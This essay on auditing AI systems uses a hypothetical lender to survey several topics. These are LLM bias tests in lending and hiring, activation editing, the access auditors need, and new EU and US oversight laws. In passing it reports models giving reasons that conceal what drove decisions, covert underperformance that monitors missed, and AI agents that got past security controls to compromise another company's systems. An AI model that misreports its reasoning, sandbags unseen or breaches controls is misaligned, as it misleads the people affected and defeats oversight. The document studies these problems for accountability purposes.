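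In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested this on loan decisions. They had one AI model read sample applications and suggest details that might affect a decision. They then edited up to 2,500 synthetic applications to add or remove each detail, and asked seven LLMs to approve or reject each version. They reported a detail if it significantly changed approvals but the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

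| Detail that raised approvals | Models affected | Rise in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Ethnic minority applicant | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |

One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about religion. The model called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one version and said his creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. Each explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that version.

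When the researchers instructed a model to apply secret biases, the method detected 85% of them. It can detect only the effects of details that a person or a model proposes for testing. It also doesn't show which effects are unfair. A lender might defend a preference for carefully written applications, but it would have to do so openly. The model's written reasons would not have revealed that preference to the lender.

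Training can make models better at describing their own behaviour, but the improvement may not come from observing it directly. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their answers. The models improved, but a different model trained on the same examples predicted those changes just as well. The lender could probably get an equally good account of its system's behaviour from an outside model trained on enough of the system's decisions.

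Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason Anthropic is trying to monitor activations directly.

### Testing bias with matched applications

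Researchers have long studied discrimination by sending employers fictitious CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these correspondence experiments to audit LLMs. A tester can repeat them thousands of times on an LLM without wasting a recruiter's time. They also avoid some problems of ordinary bias tests. The two versions of an application have identical qualifications, so different base rates can't explain a gap in results, and the tester doesn't need to know any real applicant's ethnicity.

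The result still depends on how realistic the test is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked LLMs which candidates to interview, using about 110 real CVs with names that suggested different races and sexes, and told the models not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the instruction seemed to work, and four open models showed racial gaps of no more than about two percentage points.

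The gaps grew when the researchers added details from a real company's careers page, such as its name, location and culture. In the open model Mistral Small, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking them to reason before they answered removed these gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. The largest gaps were about 12 points when averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate, and up to 15 points for some combinations of model, company details and instruction.

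Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The company's description of its culture praised diversity, but removing those phrases made little difference to the gaps. An auditor who looked only for disadvantages to Black or female candidates would therefore have passed these models, even though US law also protects white and male candidates from discrimination.

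The models' written reasoning did not reveal their bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

They then reduced the gaps by editing the activations of the open models. First, they compared the average activations for text about Black and white people, and for text about men and women, to find a direction, u, that separated each pair of groups. They then moved every candidate to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

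new activation = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, and v·u is its position along the direction. If the average position is 7 for one group and 3 for the other, the edit puts every candidate at 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when a CV suggested race only through membership of a university's alumni network, even though the researchers had found the direction using separate, artificial examples. The edit lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

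This is some of the best evidence that interpretability can help with a regulated decision, because the researchers measured its effect on decisions and compared it with written instructions, which had failed. But the method requires access to the model's activations, which a lender that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have. The tests also covered only two races and two sexes and left out the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would use.

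Newer audits suggest that results from hiring don't carry over to lending. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to four small open models twice, once with its own neighbourhood's statistics and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused applications significantly more often when they saw the original neighbourhood's statistics. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications with the white neighbourhood's statistics.

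The fourth model, from Mistral, had almost no gap in its decisions but a large one in its reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the white version. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for applications from minority neighbourhoods, although the prompts contained no information about credit history. A lender that copied that reason into a refusal notice would probably break the US rule that reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered.

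Instructions didn't reliably help. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Across the four models, instructions to comply with fair-lending law increased the use of "other" as a reason for minority neighbourhoods.

These gaps may be larger than those at a real lender. The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, which a careful lender would leave out, and they lacked credit scores, so the models had little other information to use. The models were also much smaller than those lenders are likely to use. The findings about reasons are harder to dismiss, because they show that testing only approval rates can miss a difference in how a model treats people.

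Other hiring audits have found advantages for some groups and disadvantages for others. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) covered 29 models and found that female and Black candidates had an advantage, while disabled candidates had a disadvantage. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed the disadvantage for disabled candidates.

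Biases can do more harm when many employers use similar models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in LLMs to unequal rates of exclusion from the whole job market. Suppose five employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, about 3% of people who apply to all five will get five rejections. If all five use the same model and it gives each person the same result every time, the figure will be 50%. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of one company wouldn't reveal the difference.

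Matched applications also can't detect every disadvantage. If the lender's LLM prefers good English, and fewer people in group B are fluent, the group will get fewer loans even if changing a name never changes a decision. The lender would still have to compare the groups' approval rates among its real applicants.

### Monitoring a model that someone else updates

The lender can rerun its matched applications whenever the vendor changes the model or the lender's staff change the instructions. Suppose the updated model approves only the version with a group A name in 5% of pairs, and only the version with a group B name in 2%. With about 610 pairs, the lender would have an 80% chance of detecting this three-point gap. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of that size by comparing real approval rates of around 70%, it would need about 3,800 applicants from each group, or nearly four years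 of applications.

A rise in defaults will take as long to detect as it did with the scorecard, and the vendor may have updated the model several times by then. If the lender doesn't record which version handled each application, it can't tell whether the economy or an update caused the rise.

The lender could have staff check a random sample of refusal notices and customer conversations against the original documents. Checking only the cases that customers complain about would miss mistakes that customers can't see, such as a plausible but false reason. Automated monitors can cover far more cases but can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that the company's monitors mostly missed cases in which a model did worse work without saying so.

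The lender could also ask its vendor to keep the old version available until the lender has tested the new one. That would give it time to find any gap between groups before the new model made decisions about applicants.

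## Who should do the checking, and with what access?

The EU's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems check their own work. Paid auditors, regulators, and outside researchers or journalists could do the checking instead, or repeat it. The table compares them.

| Checker | Incentive | Skills | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Wants to sell the system, but also to avoid fines and lawsuits | Knows the system best | Everything it built, but not always its customers' records |
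| Paid auditor | Wants a good reputation, but also repeat business | Often specialised, but in short supply | Whatever the contract allows |
| Regulator | Has nothing to sell, but has a limited budget | Struggles to recruit and keep specialists | Documents and data that it can demand by law |
| Researchers and journalists | Gain attention by finding a fault | Vary widely | Usually what any customer or user can see |

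### Systems that providers assess themselves

Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For lending, hiring, education and most of the Act's other listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself. The main exception is biometrics, where an outside body may have to take part. The hypothetical lender's own staff would therefore test the model, write the documentation and declare that it complies, and no outsider would have to review the model before it was used to score applicants.

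Providers can even declare that a system with a listed use isn't high-risk, as Napolitano points out. The Act allows this for minor tasks, such as sorting incoming documents, but not for systems that profile people, so the lender couldn't avoid the rules this way.

Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, interpreted the original proposal as, in effect, a Europe-wide auditing system. They thought it was a good start, but they wanted the EU to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and strengthen the safeguards on internal checks. Each of these weaknesses makes the other worse, because a lender that chooses its own measure of fairness and then assesses itself against it has two opportunities to be lenient.

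Self-assessment is quick, the provider already has the data, and there aren't enough outside experts to examine everything. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that independent organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. But they also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning of what can happen when a company under commercial pressure certifies too much of its own work.

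### What an EU regulator may demand to see

National authorities can examine a system after its provider has assessed it. Article 74 of the AI Act gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its provider used to train and test it. They can also ask for its logs, the automatic records of its operation. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documents haven't been enough.

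These powers are strong for a scorecard, because the source code would contain the whole model. A neural network's code reveals little without its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, so a provider could argue that it doesn't have to hand them over.

Companies may also delete the logs too soon. The minimum retention period is six months, although other laws, such as banking rules, may require longer. The hypothetical lender waits about a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. If only the six-month minimum applied, the lender could lawfully delete its scores before a regulator could compare them with outcomes.

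Regulators also need staff who can use their legal powers. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart has far less. Most authorities that supervise lenders and employers probably lack similar expertise. New York City's enforcers missed most of the potential violations of the city's hiring law that state auditors later found at the same companies.

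### What each kind of access allows

Auditors with black-box access can only send a system inputs and observe its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect its weights and internal calculations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company built and uses the system, including its training data, documents and records of use. The table shows what each kind of access could reveal if the lender used an LLM.

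| Access | What a checker can do | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the system | Change an input and see whether the output changes | Whether a different name changes the decision |
| Training data and documents | Trace a fault to the data or a design choice | Whether the lender tried a fairness measure and then left it out of its report |
| Logs of real use | Compare groups of real people and follow results over time | The impact ratio, and how often loan officers overrule the model |
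| Weights and internal calculations | Search for failures efficiently, study mechanisms, and retrain a copy | Whether the model's activations contain information about ethnicity |

More technical access isn't always more useful. An auditor with the lender's model weights but not its logs couldn't calculate the lender's real impact ratio, because that depends on who applied. The logs alone would be enough to calculate the ratio, but not to test whether a refused applicant would have got the loan under another name. For a regulator concerned about unequal approval rates, the logs and applicants' group data would be more useful than the weights.

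Casper and colleagues call intermediate levels of access "grey-box". For example, an auditor might see the probability that an LLM gave to "approve" as well as the word it chose. If changing a name lowers that probability from 90% to 60%, the decision may stay the same, but the auditor has found an effect that could change the decision in a less certain case.

### The case against relying on black-box audits

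Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their first reason is that nobody can try every input, so rare faults are easy to miss. Suppose lenders use a model for a million loan applications a year, and a fault affects one in 10,000, or 100 people. An auditor who tested 1,000 random applications would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault, and would need to test about 30,000 to be 95% sure of seeing it.

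An auditor with white-box access could calculate which small changes to the inputs would change the model's score most, and use them to search for failures. Without that access, she could estimate the same thing by querying the model, but for a model with 1,000 numerical inputs, each step would take about 1,000 queries instead of one calculation. The advantage of white-box access is smaller for text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount.

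A tester with only black-box access also can't tell which part of a system is responsible for a result. If a filter blocks a chatbot's abusive replies, the tester can't tell how often the underlying model writes them, or what users would see if the filter failed. An auditor who can retrain a copy of the model can look for harmful abilities that its developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of examples brought such abilities back.

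One argument for giving auditors white-box access is that examining a model's internals can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters conservatives and liberals by agreeing with them. Queries can only produce examples of its behaviour. If a probe couldn't distinguish conservative from liberal users based on the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both alike, though still far from proof.

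The opposing view is that querying a system provides the most direct evidence of what it does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Black-box access also works for any type of model. The guarantee holds only for the inputs the auditor tries, and only if she tests the version people use.

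These positions are compatible, since one sets a minimum and the other explains why an auditor may need more. How much more depends on the question being asked. For example, an auditor can show that a name changes a decision by submitting applications that differ only in the name, which doesn't require access to the model's weights. The newer experiments on LLMs also weaken the argument for interpretability tools, because in *AuditBench* the best tools for finding hidden behaviours didn't examine the model's internals. The arguments for retraining a copy of the model and for seeing the company's data and documents don't depend on interpretability tools.

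Casper and colleagues also want every audit to disclose the auditor's access and methods. This would take little effort, and without it, a reader can't tell whether the auditor spent a week querying the system or a year working inside the company. A weak audit can do harm if it gives a regulator false confidence.

### Leaks, trade secrets and cost

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. A stolen model could help a competitor, and it could also help criminals if it had dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues accept that the risk is real but think that companies can control it in three ways:

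- an interface that lets auditors run tests on the model's internals without copying its weights;
- a secure room at the company's offices, similar to the on-site inspections that more than 300 experts carry out for the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- contracts and laws that punish leaks, as in financial auditing.

They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. The interface is the least proven of the three, because some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested one secure method together by January 2026, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

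Another method could protect applicants' privacy as well as trade secrets. The auditor writes her tests using a mock model and invented data, and the lender runs them on its real model and data. The lender could then give her totals for groups A and B without revealing any applicant's ethnicity. But she would still need a way to confirm that the lender had run the tests unchanged and on all its records.

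Trade secrecy is a better argument against publishing information than against showing it to an inspector. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where it required companies to give disputed secrets to an authority or a court. Some companies may resist access for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. Casper and colleagues note that closer inspection can expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits.

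Cost is a more serious objection. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level of assurance | Duration | Estimated cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
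| Moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

When the proposal was written, only the first level existed, in a few early pilots, and the proposal describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. Many of the people behind it work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have expertise but would also gain from more demand for audits.

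Even the cheapest of these audits would cost the hypothetical lender at least $150 per applicant. A two-input scorecard doesn't need such an elaborate audit. But if 1,000 lenders used the same vendor's LLM, they could split the cost of a $600,000 audit, paying $600 each, and then separately test how the model treated their own applicants.

### Keeping an auditor independent

A company can tailor its explanations, or the samples it gives an auditor, to make its system look better than it is. Independence and access to data together reduce this risk. An independent auditor can choose the measures and keep her tests secret until she runs them. If she also has the complete logs, she can choose which cases to examine.

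If 10% of the lender's 600 refusal notices give a false reason, an auditor who picks 50 notices at random has a better than 99% chance of including at least one false one. That figure doesn't apply if the lender picks the 50. The auditor should also check that the log contains all 2,000 decisions and that the version she tests is the one the lender uses.

An auditor who depends on the lender for income may not check thoroughly. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes evaluators as auditing systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues warn that such arrangements can turn into "rubber stamping", and cite accounting scandals such as Enron, where auditors relied on a few large clients. AI evaluators are vulnerable to pressure even when they charge nothing, because a developer can refuse them access to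 its next model.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they have little reason to care about harms that never lead to a claim. There is little evidence about which arrangement works best, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one. A regulator could at least assign the auditors, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one.

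California has started to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026 its governor signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems and the other a state registry of AI auditors, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Only people and companies on the registry will be allowed to offer AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that contributed to the legislation. The Coalition also reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

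A registry could make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but it could also exclude useful critics. If the state interpreted "audit" broadly, a journalist or academic who tested a system without the company's help might need to register first.

### How outsiders found bias in Facebook's job adverts

Two rulings in 2025 began with a test by the campaign group Global Witness, which had no access to Facebook's code. The group found that Facebook showed some job adverts mostly to one sex. In February, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that the way Facebook's algorithm delivered job adverts was discriminatory, and France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion in October. Napolitano notes that other investigations had found similar patterns in Germany, Switzerland and the United States.

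The test was possible because anyone can buy an advert on Facebook, and Facebook gives advertisers figures on who saw it. Global Witness could therefore control the input and observe the output. The group also had much more reason to investigate the pattern than Meta, which was willing to defend it. Meta told the French regulator that its algorithm was like a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine and not a gardening one.

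That comparison isn't convincing for jobs, because a woman who never sees an advert for a mechanic's job can't apply for it, while missing a gardening advert does her little harm. Meta may have predicted accurately who would be interested, but that wouldn't settle whether the result was lawful.

The test also showed only that there was a large difference in who saw the adverts, not which data or calculations caused it. An investigator would need Meta's records, and probably access to the algorithm, to find the cause. Outsiders also tend to study systems they can access. They can't buy access to the hypothetical lender's model, and submitting invented loan applications could break the law. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith, some of whom must currently break a company's terms of use to do so. This would help with chatbots and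 other services open to the public, but it wouldn't give outsiders access to the lender's logs.

### Laws for frontier developers

The newest laws on independent checks cover frontier developers. They deal mainly with severe risks, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks, and none specifically requires interpretability or a test for bias between groups. If a frontier model caused every lender that used it to reject reliable borrowers from group B, these laws probably wouldn't require its developer to find out.

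| Law | Main requirement after release | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Monitor the model and report serious incidents | External evaluation, if a qualified assessor is available |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Update a published safety framework every year | Annual audit from 2028 |

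The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to requiring real monitoring. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must have independent experts evaluate their models, including after release. But the duty applies only if a developer can find qualified assessors, which could be a large loophole while so few exist. The code is also voluntary, although following it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and China's AI companies hadn't signed it. The Act itself lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

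California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Its main duties for large developers are to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government power to verify their claims. So far the law involves much more trust than verification, because it doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a model. Developers must also submit summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but they may do so confidentially (California Legislature).

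A requirement to report incidents helps only if the law's definition covers the incident. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents got past security controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which is promoting a stricter bill, says in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether even this met SB 53's threshold for a report. The office also argues that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control came from companies that chose to disclose them.

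SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law requires safety frameworks and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

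Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Transparency Coalition adds that the law sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing their results. Developers must also publish a report before they release a new or modified model. If auditors only confirm that a developer followed its own framework, they could approve a company that followed a poor plan. A yearly audit could also miss several new versions of a model unless important changes trigger extra checks, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

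### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The ASSURE Act (AB 1), a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would have the state place outside evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

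The bill also specifies what could happen after a bad result, which the incident-reporting laws mostly leave open. The state's emergency services office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A companion bill, SB 27, would monitor companies' priorities more than their models' performance. Developers would have to report monthly how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers, and those reports would be independently verified.

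State-assigned evaluators would solve part of the independence problem, because a developer couldn't choose them. They could also notice risks before a model reached the public, when outside researchers can't yet test it. But evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its assumptions, so the state might need to rotate them and have others review their work. The state would also have to compete with AI companies for the few qualified people.

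Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports AB 1, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems, and reports that individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed it. He expects critics to argue that strict rules help the largest companies, and replies that this bill meaningfully restricts only those companies. California's legislators have not yet voted on it. If they pass it, Congress could still override parts of it. A draft federal bill would, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.
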